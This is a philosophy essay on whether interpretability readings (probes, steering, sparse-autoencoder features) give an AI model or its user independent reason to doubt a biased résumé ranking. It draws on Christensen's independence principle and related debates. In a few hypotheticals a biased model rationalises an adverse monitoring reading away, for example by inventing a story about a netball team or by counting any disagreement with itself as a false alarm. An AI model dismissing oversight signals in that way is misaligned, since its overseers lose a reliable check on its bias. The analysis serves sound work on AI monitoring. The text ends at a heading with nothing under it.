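# Interpretability signals as independent reasons for self-doubt

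## Self-doubt and the tools that look inside a model

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has reasoned, rather than about the subject of their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how much it should change a person's mind. Interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between the input and the output. If a reading from inside an AI model suggests that the model's reasoning was biased, is that a good reason to trust its conclusion less?

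Suppose a company asks a language model to rank forty résumés against a job description. The model ranks Dana first and Martin fourth, and reports high confidence. Its written reasons mention relevant projects and years of experience, and the recruiter finds nothing to object to. An engineer then uses a tool to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracks whether a candidate is a man or a woman. The engineer neutralizes that direction, changes nothing else, and runs the ranking again. The model now ranks Martin first and Dana fourth.

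The case is invented, but its elements have been observed in real models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found race and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, even though the models' written reasons sounded neutral. It also isn't safe to assume which group such a gap will favor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onward favored women or showed no gap.

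*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, and leaves it to further inquiry whether the shift is unfair. The engineer's result concerns bias in this descriptive sense. It gives no information about Dana's or Martin's qualifications, so it is puzzling that it should matter to the question of who is better qualified.

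### Evidence about the candidates and evidence about the ranking

The standard example in philosophy, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is about Aisha, a pilot who is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other. She calculates that she has enough, and her evidence does support that conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this sort of calculation at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

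The gauges and maps are Aisha's first-order evidence because they bear directly on the question she is trying to answer. The altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on how reliable her reasoning is. Although it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, she would be reckless to ignore it and head out over the Pacific.

In the hiring case, the résumés and the job description are first-order evidence, and the engineer's result is higher-order evidence. The result bears on the ranking only through the process that produced the ranking. That process can be called the suspect process, meaning the part of an agent's reasoning whose reliability is in doubt.

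A person who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall can still say that the wall looked red, and that looking red is normally a decent reason to think a wall is red. Aisha has no such reassurance, because she has come to doubt whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion and whether she read them properly. The recruiter has a similar problem with the model's written reasons, which look good, but a biased process could have produced reasons that look just as good.

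Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change a first-order belief. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, compares their positions on cases where the warning is misleading. On "defeat" views, the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent must give up the belief. On the "right-reason" view, the agent keeps the belief and should give up its judgment that it reasoned badly. "Level-splitters" allow the agent to keep both, so it may rationally believe something while also judging that it isn't justified in believing it. Philosophers call that combination epistemic akrasia, and to many of them it looks like a defect.

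*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses an example to argue against ignoring such evidence altogether. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, just as she should if an atlas, even an outdated one, gave the capital as Augusta, although only the atlas is about Maine. The opposing view has some appeal, since a believer whose reasons are good can count it as luck that an outside influence pushed her in the right direction. Still, Vavova's answer seems right, at least for cases as stark as hypnosis. It is harder to say which less stark cases resemble it.

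### When doubt is called for

Vavova's paper is about irrelevant influences, her term for factors that affected a person's belief but don't bear on whether it is true. Upbringing is the usual example. Every belief has such influences somewhere in its history, so they can't all make a belief irrational, and she needs a way to pick out the ones that do. Her test case, Primed, runs as follows.

A woman in an experiment watches a short video and then reads some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, a subject she knows nothing about. She finds the data overwhelming and goes home with a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her that, for half of the participants, they had hidden subliminal cues in the video to prime them to read the data in a particular way. All the primed participants came to believe what the cues suggested and found the data compelling. The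 experimenters can't tell her which group she was in.

She might reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been lucky enough to escape the priming. This is a bad reply because it relies on the opinion that the email called into question to show that the opinion is sound. Yet the experimenter, who also thinks that pet therapy works, could reasonably say the same about herself. Someone may once have primed her too, but she has no evidence like the participant's, which puts the chance of priming at one in two.

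Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from this. Under the principle, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about a claim, you must revise your confidence in it "accordingly—insofar as you can". The wording is deliberately loose, and several of the terms need explaining.

"Mistaken" includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as holding a false belief, so even a correct ranking could fall under the principle. "Independent" means independent of the claim in doubt and of the arguments and evidence for it. This condition closely resembles the philosopher David Christensen's Independence principle. In the hiring case, it rules out the reply that the gender direction did no harm because Dana's résumé shows she is the stronger candidate.

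"Accordingly" doesn't specify the size of the revision or even its direction, and nobody can correct for an influence without knowing its direction. The recruiter who learns only that gender affected the ranking doesn't know whether to move Dana up or down. She can't work this out from general knowledge, because the audit found that the gap has changed sign between generations of models. If she also learns that the edit lowered Dana in the ranking, she knows which way to correct.

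Vavova uses two cases about brains in vats (BIV) to distinguish evidence of error from the bare thought that one might be in error. In Possible BIV, two people are having coffee and one remarks that it would be odd if they were really brains in vats, stimulated to experience this conversation. In Probable BIV, the friend confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat and simulate the coffee (heads) or just buy the coffee (tails). She won't say how the coin landed. The remark in Possible BIV only raises a possibility that was there all along, while the confession makes that possibility probable and so gives the listener a new reason to worry.

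The remark that any language model could have an unnoticed bias is comparable to Possible BIV. An adverse reading on this particular ranking can be comparable to Probable BIV if the tool is reliable, although real readings don't come with an exact probability such as 50 percent. A recruiter who has only read audits of similar models is somewhere between the two cases. Her worry has some basis, because she has evidence that models of this kind sometimes favor one group, but she has learned nothing specific about Dana and Martin.

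Vavova rejects a rule stronger than this principle, under which people must lower their confidence whenever they lack independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because a person who set aside all her beliefs would have nothing left with which to evaluate evidence. So the recruiter doesn't need a clean scan of the model's internals before trusting a ranking. She needs to change her mind only if she finds good reason for doubt, and whether the engineer's tool provides one depends on what it measures.

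### What goes in and what comes out

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "she" can pick up something from a name three lines earlier. A feed-forward step (MLP, in the notation below) then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

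h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the total just after the attention step. All the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input are its activations. Anyone with access to the model can record them more or less exactly. The difficulty lies in saying what they mean, and each kind of tool goes about that differently.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for gender, researchers run the model on résumés labelled "man" or "woman", record the activations at some layer, and fit weights that predict the label from those activations. The probe can then compute a score from the model's activations on a new résumé.

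If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, a first name on a résumé usually indicates the candidate's gender, so a probe should be able to recover gender even if the model ignores it when ranking candidates. The probe may also be responding to something correlated with gender, such as a sport. Researchers can guard against one kind of misleading result by training the same sort of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

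In **steering**, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. They first choose a direction v in the activations, often by averaging the activations for each of two groups of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. They then replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers.

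Karvonen and Marks use a variant that suits the hiring case. They find the midpoint between the two groups' averages along the direction and move each activation to that point along it, so the model can't use that direction to tell the groups apart. If each activation had only two numbers, and the first represented gender, men might average 4 on it and women −2. The midpoint would be 1, so a résumé with the activation (3, 5) would become (1, 5). The second number, which might relate to experience, wouldn't change.

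If Dana and Martin swap places after such an edit, changing the direction changed the ranking, which a probe alone can't establish. Barez and colleagues treat this as evidence of causal influence and warn against concluding more than that. One edit can disturb several things at once, or produce its effect by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use, and a direction that works on one task may not work on another. If an edit changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the information doesn't affect the ranking, since it may do so by another route.

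A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers associate with a concept. Individual neurons are often poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each activation into a much longer list of mostly inactive entries and rebuilds the original from that list. They name an entry, such as "women's first names", by looking at the texts on which it is strongly active. The autoencoder can then measure the strength of each named feature in new activations.

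A feature's high strength shows that the model's internal state resembles its state on the texts used to name the feature. It doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. Barez and colleagues define features as causally relevant, but they also report that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory. It therefore seems wiser to use the word "feature" loosely, without assuming a causal role, and to test what a feature does by steering.

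Any of these results counts as an interpretability signal when someone offers it as evidence about a model's internal processing. An adverse reading indicates that the suspect process is biased or unreliable, and a reassuring reading indicates that it isn't.

### The model's doubt and the recruiter's doubt

So far the recruiter has done most of the doubting, and her position is the easier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that there is nothing logically odd about doubting someone else's competence, whereas a person who doubts her own judgment has to use that judgment to do so. In the entry's example, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept in 36 hours. She should feel some pressure to lower her confidence and recheck her work or ask a colleague. A rested colleague can check the same chart without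 that worry.

The recruiter is like the colleague if she has read all forty résumés and formed her own view. An adverse reading on the model then gives her no reason to doubt that view, unless the model's list swayed her. If she has read only the list, she relies on it roughly as Aisha relies on her fuel gauge, and learning of a fault in the model lowers her confidence in what she took from it.

The model has no internal equivalent of a rested colleague. If someone puts the engineer's result into its input and asks it to reconsider, the same network that produced the ranking has to weigh the result. The model may still learn something new from it. Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains, the information that shapes which conclusions it reaches and keeps, and the information it can draw on when judging whether those conclusions are justified. These need not be the same. A probe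 gives evidence about the first and steering about the second. If the model receives the reading as text, it may then be able to assess its ranking in light of an influence it hadn't noticed.

"Belief" and "confidence" apply to models in a functional sense. A model believes that Dana is the strongest candidate if it is in a state that leads it to rank her first, to say so when asked, and to draft her invitation. Its confidence is the probability it reports or its behavior implies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) obtained reported confidence by showing models a question with their own earlier answer and having them pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). An experimenter can compare these reports with how often the answers are right without taking a view on whether the model has experiences.

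There are two objections to the idea that interpretability signals can give the model or the recruiter an independent reason for doubt. First, the tools read the same activations that a corrupted process might distort. Second, their output depends on labels and assumptions that their designers chose.

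## What a reason for self-doubt must be independent of

The two objections concern different ways a tool can lack independence. It might go wrong whenever the reasoning it checks goes wrong, or its results might depend on someone with a stake in the answer. Epistemologists who write about self-doubt usually use "independent" in a third sense. Their sense is the best starting point because it explains why a doubting agent needs independent evidence.

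### Alicia's birthday puzzle

The philosopher David Christensen has done the most to work this sense out. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, describes a case that he calls Logic on Drugs. A source whom Alicia has good reason to trust tells her two things:

(A) Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.

(B) Either Kayla was born in May, or the twins Layla and Lola both were.

Alicia works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was (P). She is .99 confident of P, and her reasoning is valid: if Karla was born in May, Kayla wasn't, so by B the twins were. Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug before she began. People on this drug feel clear-headed, but when they become confident of something through this sort of reasoning, they are wrong 30% of the time. Alicia has taken it at parties and has been wrong at the same rate. She lowers her confidence in P to about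 .7.

Christensen takes .7 to be the right response, even though Alicia made no mistake. She may not argue that A and B are true, so P is true, and that since she correctly believed P, the drug didn't affect her today. That argument relies on the inference from A and B to P, which the drug put in doubt. Someone whose logic the drug had ruined could argue the same way for a false conclusion and find the argument just as convincing.

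Alicia arrives at the figure of .7 by setting aside the logic of the puzzle and asking how likely P is, given that someone with this drug in her system became highly confident of it. Christensen calls the answer her independent hypothetical credence, where a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. It is hypothetical because it is conditional on her having reached a certain opinion, and independent because it doesn't depend on the support that A and B give to P. Christensen himself thinks Alicia's final confidence should equal this number. He words the principle more loosely, saying that her confidence should "reflect" the number, because some philosophers give higher-order evidence less weight than he does.

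The number can also be higher than the agent's original confidence. A hiker who puts the chance of rain at .5 and learns that she is usually too optimistic about the weather should raise her estimate. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, separates the question of whether to revise a belief from the question of what to believe instead. In his example, Ron the Republican and Don the Democrat each think their own party will probably win an election, and each learns that he is habitually underconfident about political outcomes he wants. Both should revise, whatever their opinions are about, but Ron should become more confident of a Republican win and Don of a Democratic one. The recruiter likewise needed to know that there was a bias and in which direction.

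### Why the principle took four versions

Christensen's preliminary version has the agent assess her reliability independently of her reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. One of his examples shows why she shouldn't set aside the evidence itself as well. Two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Normally each should lose a good deal of confidence. But if one of them knows that the other does badly with totals that contain 7s, and that today's total contains three 7s, she should lose less confidence than usual. She has to look at the figures on the bill to know that the total contains those 7s.

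So the same figures determine what the shares are and also affect how likely her friend is to have got the shares wrong. Christensen's second version removes only the direct support that the evidence gives to the conclusion, which he calls its first-order bearing. The agent can still use the evidence to judge reliability.

This version also settles what "reasoning" means. If Alicia had to set aside only her particular train of thought, she could still appeal to the fact that A and B entail P and regain her confidence. Han van Wietmarschen has defended a narrow reading of this kind for some disagreements, arguing that a friend's dissent suggests a slip on one occasion rather than a general inability. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, replies that many warnings apply beyond a single occasion. A pilot who knows her altitude before she looks at the gauges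 has reason to distrust any fuel calculation she might go on to make. Similarly, if a model responds to an adverse reading by ranking the résumés again from scratch, there is reason to distrust the second ranking because it comes from the same suspect process.

The third version covers cases where nobody can isolate the relevant evidence. Dora thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, and Esa, who is as well informed as she is, thinks a meteor did. Their evidence comes from geology, biology, astronomy and elsewhere, with no clear boundary. Christensen proposes setting aside the first-order bearing of all the agent's evidence on the conclusion. Much of that evidence still has an effect, as his Two Diseases case shows, so Dora does not have to forget everything she knows about dinosaurs.

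Freny, a doctor, orders a blood test. The result rules out one disease by very simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins complicated statistical thinking but doesn't affect simple thinking. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease and become much less confident about the second, even though both conclusions come from the same test. Christensen's method implies this. A competent doctor whose simple reasoning is intact has concluded that the first disease is absent, so it probably is. The same argument doesn't work for the second disease, because she reached that conclusion with damaged statistical reasoning. Freny has set aside what the test shows, but she can recover most of that information from the fact that she drew a particular conclusion from it.

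Two Diseases suggests that an adverse reading can have a narrow effect. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence, and the model has checked which candidates hold one. Evidence that gender affects how it weighs leadership experience needn't make it doubt that check. The model should lower its confidence only in the conclusions that the evidence concerns.

Finally, some agents receive the warning before they have formed any opinion. An engineer could put a probe reading into a model's input before it ranks anyone, so there would be no original ranking to assess. For these cases, Christensen takes the credence c that the first-order evidence would support and asks how likely P is, given that a relevantly similar agent reached c from that agent's own evidence. He uses a similar agent because the agent herself remembers forming no such opinion. To suppose that she had formed one and forgotten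 it, she would have to suppose that something else was wrong with her too. This final version makes the order of the evidence irrelevant, as it should be.

An independent hypothetical credence isn't an ordinary conditional probability. Suppose Alicia considers only the logical truth "if A and B, then P". Standard probability theory gives it probability 1 whatever else is true, but a drugged Alicia should be only about .7 confident of it. Christensen accepts this departure from the theory as a drawback of taking higher-order evidence seriously.

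### Facts about reasoning

The bill with 7s and Alicia's forbidden argument illustrate what an agent may use to judge how reliable her reasoning was. She may use facts about the reasoning, but she may not assume that it was sound.

In Christensen's clearest example, two friends add up some numbers, and each checks the result several times with pencil and calculator. One gets 17 and the other says 13. The first friend should remain confident, although she had no earlier reason to think she was better at arithmetic. She can defend her confidence without assuming that the answer is 17. Two clear-headed people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, careless or unwell, and she knows that she isn't.

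She could have argued that her friend does badly with 7s before she saw the sum. A useful test of whether a defense is legitimate is whether the agent could have offered it without knowing what her reasoning was about or whether it was correct. The argument about 7s passes this test, but Alicia's fails because it needs the premise that A and B entail P.

A model that receives an adverse reading could point out that it compared each pair of résumés twice, or that the tool often gives false alarms on short lists. Both facts would be relevant even if the ranking turned out to be wrong. The model could also mention that it seemed to find strong reasons for preferring Dana, though that should carry little weight if biased models usually seem to find strong reasons too. But it must not argue that those reasons were in fact good.

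### Three kinds of independence

Christensen's principle governs how an agent argues about its own reliability. An argument could satisfy this principle and still rely on a tool that provides poor evidence, so two further kinds of independence matter.

An assessment is independent of the soundness of the disputed reasoning if it doesn't need that reasoning to be correct. This is Christensen's sense.

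A signal has independence of errors if it doesn't tend to go wrong in the same cases as the suspect process. Let B be the proposition that gender swayed a particular ranking. The model's written reasons give some indication of whether B is true, and a probe gives another. Let C mean that the written reasons look clean and S that the probe finds nothing. Their errors are independent if

P(C and S | B) = P(C | B) × P(S | B),

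and if the same equation holds with not-B in place of B. Suppose that gender swayed 100 rankings, that the written reasons look clean in 50 of them, and that the probe catches 70 of the 100. If the errors are independent, the probe should catch about 35 of the 50 with clean-looking reasons. If all 30 of its misses fall among those 50, it catches only 20, and those are the rankings for which the recruiter most needs it.

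A signal has independence of origin if its labels and assumptions come neither from the suspect process nor from a party to the dispute. This is close to what Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call ontic independence, which holds between lines of evidence that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Their example of what can happen without it is the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had discovered inside bacteria. One of them, Fitz-James, saw it through both light and electron microscopes, but his observations all relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists now think the structure was an artifact. Shared assumptions are dangerous when they might well be false. Two instruments can safely both depend on wave optics, because wave optics is extremely well confirmed.

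An assessment can be independent in one of these three ways but not in another. Suppose Alicia asks her friend Bea to check the birthday puzzle. Alicia isn't relying on her own logic, so her assessment is independent of its soundness. But suppose Bea has taken the same drug, and it makes everyone get the same puzzles wrong. Bea's agreement is then almost worthless as evidence, because her errors aren't independent of Alicia's.

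Next, suppose that Martin, annoyed at coming fourth, pays for a probe and labels the training examples himself. The probe lacks independence of origin, since Martin is a party to the dispute. Engineers then test it on rankings with and without a planted bias. They find that its mistakes are unrelated to whether the model's written reasons look clean, so it does have independence of errors. Martin's involvement was a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't justify ignoring the result.

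Suppose a university laboratory with no connection to the model or the candidates builds a tool from its own labels. The model decides how far to trust the tool by counting its false alarms, and it counts an adverse reading as a false alarm whenever the model still agrees with its own ranking. The tool's origin is independent, but the model's assessment of the tool depends on the disputed reasoning being sound. A better tool cannot prevent this, because the fault lies in how the model uses the reading.

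Separate origins don't guarantee independent errors either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. A detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, against 40% for each trait among the others, so each clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer comes from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others. Together, the clues therefore reduce the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from a half to a third, even though the methods for analyzing hair and blood share no important assumptions.

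Stegenga and Menon prove that this can't happen if each clue supports the hypothesis on its own and the two are independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. They admit that investigators can rarely know that these conditions hold.

### When a second reading adds nothing

Philosophers of science have studied what happens when two pieces of evidence share a source of error. Most people assume that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than repetitive evidence, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which this variety-of-evidence thesis sometimes fails. Claveau (2013) argues in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the failure depends on an odd conception of unreliability.

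In a simplified version of the model, a source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth is. Bovens and Hartmann treat each of its reports as a separate toss of a weighted coin, so two positive reports in a row are some evidence that the source is reliable. As a result, two positive reports from one source are better evidence than one each from two separate sources whenever (1 − a) × (1 − r) is greater than .5.

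Claveau objects that scientific methods seldom fail like this. If a computer calculates a misleading correlation, running the same command on the same data will give the same misleading number. He therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source is always biased in one direction, which means that a second positive report from the same source adds no further evidence.

Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of .5, and r and a are both .2. One positive report raises the probability to .69, and positive reports from two separate sources raise it to .84. Two positive reports from a single source raise it to .88 if an unreliable source tosses coins, but leave it at .69 if an unreliable source has a fixed bias.

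Probes are much more like Claveau's biased sources than like coin-tossers. Running a probe twice on the same stored activations gives the same score. Two probes trained on the same badly labelled résumés will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a recruiter shouldn't count their agreement as two independent reasons for doubt.

Even Claveau's version of the thesis has exceptions. When he allowed for partial independence, he found cases in which more independence meant less support, though only where initial trust in each source was below about .18, and such exceptions depend on how one measures degrees of independence. In later work, Claveau and Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that any measure of probabilistic independence captures the kind of variety that matters. He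 favors asking which rival explanations the evidence can eliminate, which seems a useful supplement here. If a probe detects gender, one rival explanation is that the model stores the information but never uses it. A steering test can help rule that out, whereas a second probe can't.

### Two apparent counterexamples

Some critics think that agents may sometimes rely on the reasoning in dispute. Christensen discusses a case of Andrew Moon's called Reliable Source. Boris knows that Cho is reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if Peggy is at the party, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Boris then meets Quinn, about whom he knows nothing else, and Quinn says that Peggy isn't there. Boris concludes from Cho's two statements that Quinn is unreliable about this, and ignores what Quinn says. This seems reasonable, but he has apparently used the disputed belief to dismiss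 the person who disputes it. Moon would therefore add exceptions to the principle.

Christensen answers that Boris can defend his belief without assuming that Peggy is at the party. A source he knows to be reliable made a claim, a source he knows nothing about denied it, and the reliable source had warned him not to trust the other one if the claim was true. People in that position are usually right to keep their belief, whatever the claim is. This argument uses facts about Boris's evidence, so the principle needs no exception.

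Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving offer a harder case. A student is taking a mathematics test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a question about dice, she is drawn to answer C. She then notices that C counts the 2 twice, and chooses A. A friend who is just as good at mathematics chooses C. The student can surely conclude that her friend fell for the decoy. Arsenault and Irving point out that if she wanted to be certain, she would recheck the mathematics, not ask herself whether C had really seemed like a decoy. They infer that she is relying on the mathematics itself, and that she may do so because it explains her friend's error.

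Christensen changes the test so that it contains as many correct answers that look like decoys as real decoys. In past disagreements of this sort, the friend has been right as often as the student. The student's mathematical reasoning and her explanation of her friend's mistake are the same as before, but now she clearly can't dismiss her friend. So a fact about her reasoning must have justified her in the original case, namely that people who seem to spot a decoy on an ordinary test are usually right. Rechecking the mathematics helps because an answer that survives a second check is more likely to be correct.

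This seems to me the best argument for the principle.

 It holds the disputed reasoning fixed, changes only the evidence about reliability, and finds that the verdict changes too.

Once the student has dismissed her friend on these grounds, she may use the mathematics again, for instance to explain her friend's mistake. That is why "you counted the 2 twice" sounds natural coming from her.

These cases bear on how a model should respond to a misleading adverse reading. Suppose Dana really is the strongest candidate, the model ranked her first for good reasons, and the tool has given a false alarm. In a case like Moon's, a trusted auditor has already told the model that Dana is the strongest candidate and that, if she is, this tool will misfire. On both Moon's view and Christensen's, the model can then stay confident. In a case like Arsenault and Irving's, the model notices that Dana captained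 a netball team and works out that the tool mistook the sport for her gender. On their view, the model could dismiss the reading because it has explained the error. On Christensen's view, it could dismiss the reading only if models that offer such explanations usually turn out to be right. Christensen's condition is safer, because a biased model could easily invent a plausible story about netball.

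### Keeping a sound conclusion

Other philosophers object to the central claim that an agent who reasoned well should lose confidence because of a misleading warning. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is clearest when the evidence entails the conclusion. Suppose a pilot's gauges and maps entail that she has enough fuel. A warning about hypoxia removes none of that evidence, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, the pilot violates that requirement by suspending judgment.

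A defender of Christensen could add exceptions to the rule, rank some rules above others, or propose a single rule that covers every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a warning could cast doubt on any of these too. The defender must either keep adding rules forever or accept that some rule is immune to such doubt, but then the original rule might as well have been the immune one.

Christensen gives two cases that Lasonen-Aarnio's side needs to explain. In one, a student knows that a test assigns its correct answers at random to five letters, so she gives answer C, which is "15", a credence of .2. She then reads the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and becomes almost certain of C. In the other, she works out the same sum, gets 15, and learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get four out of five such sums wrong. Her confidence should fall to around .2. Her evidence entails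 the answer 15 in both cases, but it overrides only the statistic about letters. Christensen can explain the difference, because only the drug gives the student a reason not to rely on her calculation, though this doesn't solve Lasonen-Aarnio's regress.

Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson are level-splitters, who hold that each belief should follow its own evidence. Faced with the misleading reading, the model should remain confident that Dana is the strongest candidate, because the résumés support that, and should also accept that its reasoning was probably biased, because the reading supports that. This view is attractive because it uses all the evidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that it would let the model clear itself of bias in an absurd way. If the model received an adverse reading on each of fifty rankings and kept its confidence in every one, it could count fifty correct rankings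 and conclude from that record that it was never biased.

Michael Titelbaum agrees with Horowitz that an agent shouldn't hold a belief while judging it irrational, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Christensen's. On his right-reason view, rational agents can't be mistaken about what rationality requires of them. If the résumés support ranking Dana first, the model should rank her first and reject any suggestion that they don't. It could presumably still accept that gender influenced the ranking, since that is a claim about what caused the ranking rather than about what the résumés support.

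Critics usually call the right-reason view dogmatic, but it also has a practical problem in the hiring case. A second model could receive the same adverse reading and find its own reasons just as convincing, but have ranked the candidates badly. On Titelbaum's view, the first model should keep its ranking and the second should give its ranking up. A recruiter can't act on that advice unless she already knows which model reasoned well. Christensen's principle gives both models the same estimate of reliability if they reached the same confidence and have the same evidence about themselves. The drawback is that the model that reasoned well loses confidence in a correct answer.

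A level-splitter can accept that an adverse interpretability reading is excellent evidence about how the model reached its ranking, and that engineers should investigate. Level-splitters disagree with Christensen about whether the model should also become less confident about Dana.

Christensen admits that his principle doesn't cover every case. In one of his examples, Hui takes a drug that damages both her logic and her ability to make allowances for drugs. Any estimate she makes of her own reliability comes from an ability that she has reason to distrust, and Christensen has no firm view about what she should believe. His more realistic example is Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is convinced that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may have distorted this opinion. His loathing may also distort his estimate of how large that distortion is. Christensen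 thinks that Isaac should lower his confidence further to allow for this, but has no formula for how much further. A model would be in Isaac's position if the bias that affected its ranking also affected how it interpreted the engineer's evidence of that bias.

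## Whether reading the suspect system's own activations defeats independence

A probe for gender bias takes its input from the same network that ranked Dana above Martin. If bias corrupted the ranking, the probe's input also came from a corrupted process, so it seems odd to rely on that input. The usual philosophical cases don't raise this worry. Christensen mentions someone who compares the CVs of a man and a woman and then gets evidence that he tends to overrate men's CVs. He might get that evidence from a psychologist or a published study, neither of which depends on his own reading of the CVs.

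### The argument from shared activations

One can set the worry out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reading gives someone a good reason to doubt a process only if the reading is independent of that process.
2. Engineers compute interpretability signals from activations that the suspect process produced.
3. Whatever someone computes from a process's products is not independent of that process.
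4. So interpretability signals never give anyone a good reason to doubt the process that produced the activations.

Premise 2 is plainly true. Only premises 1 and 3 mention independence, and the word must mean the same thing in both for the conclusion to follow.

In Christensen's sense, an assessment is independent if it doesn't need the disputed reasoning to be correct. Premise 1 is plausible on this reading, because it is more or less his principle. But premise 3 is false, because it is possible to compute something from a process's products without assuming that the process worked properly. A mechanic who listens to an engine knocking doesn't assume that the engine is working properly.

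Premise 3 also looks obvious for a different reason. The reading depends causally on the process, so if the network had computed different numbers, the probe would have given a different score. But if this is what dependence means, premise 1 is false, because every useful measuring tool depends causally on what it measures. Without that dependence, a reading couldn't carry any information about the state of the process. Suppose a probe flags the same share of rankings whether or not gender swayed them. Its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the suspicion is true than if it is false, is then 1, and a flag should change nobody's mind.

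Someone who finds both premises obvious is therefore probably taking independence to mean "doesn't assume the reasoning was sound" in premise 1 and "isn't caused by the process" in premise 3.

The argument fails if "independence" means independence of origin, because an engineer who reads a network's activations needn't get her labels or assumptions from the network. It is more serious if the word means that the tool's errors are independent of the process's errors. Even then, premise 1 is too strong, since a tool whose mistakes partly overlap with those of the process can still provide some evidence. Premise 3 is an empirical guess about how tools go wrong, though it may be right about some tools.

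### Blood samples and old answers

Suppose someone drugs Alicia before she does the birthday puzzle, and a laboratory later finds the drug in her blood. It would be a mistake for her to ignore the result because the blood came from the same body as the bad reasoning. The laboratory's method works whether or not she can do logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt has a similar example. A pilot at 10,500 feet, worried about hypoxia, could check her blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter. The entry mentions the device as a way for her to learn that she is fine, but a low reading would be just as informative.

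A defender of premise 3 could reply that blood and oxygen are only conditions under which someone reasons, while a network's activations are the steps of the computation itself and so are much closer to the thing in doubt. This is a fair point about the blood test, but the premise is still false. Suppose someone has kept Alicia's answers to a hundred birthday puzzles that she did on the drug, and thirty are wrong. Those answers are products of her reasoning, yet they are about the best evidence anyone could have of how well she reasons on the drug.

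Alicia can't mark the answers herself while she is still drugged, of course, but a sober friend could.

The same is true of intermediate steps. If the friend looks through Alicia's rough work and sees that she has read "unless" as "if and only if", he has found a reason to doubt her conclusion in the reasoning itself. Using a probe is more like reading that rough work than like taking a blood test. Alicia writes in a language the friend can read, while someone has to work out what a network's activations mean. This makes the engineer more likely than the friend to be wrong, but her findings still don't depend on the network having reasoned well.

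### Treating a mind as an instrument

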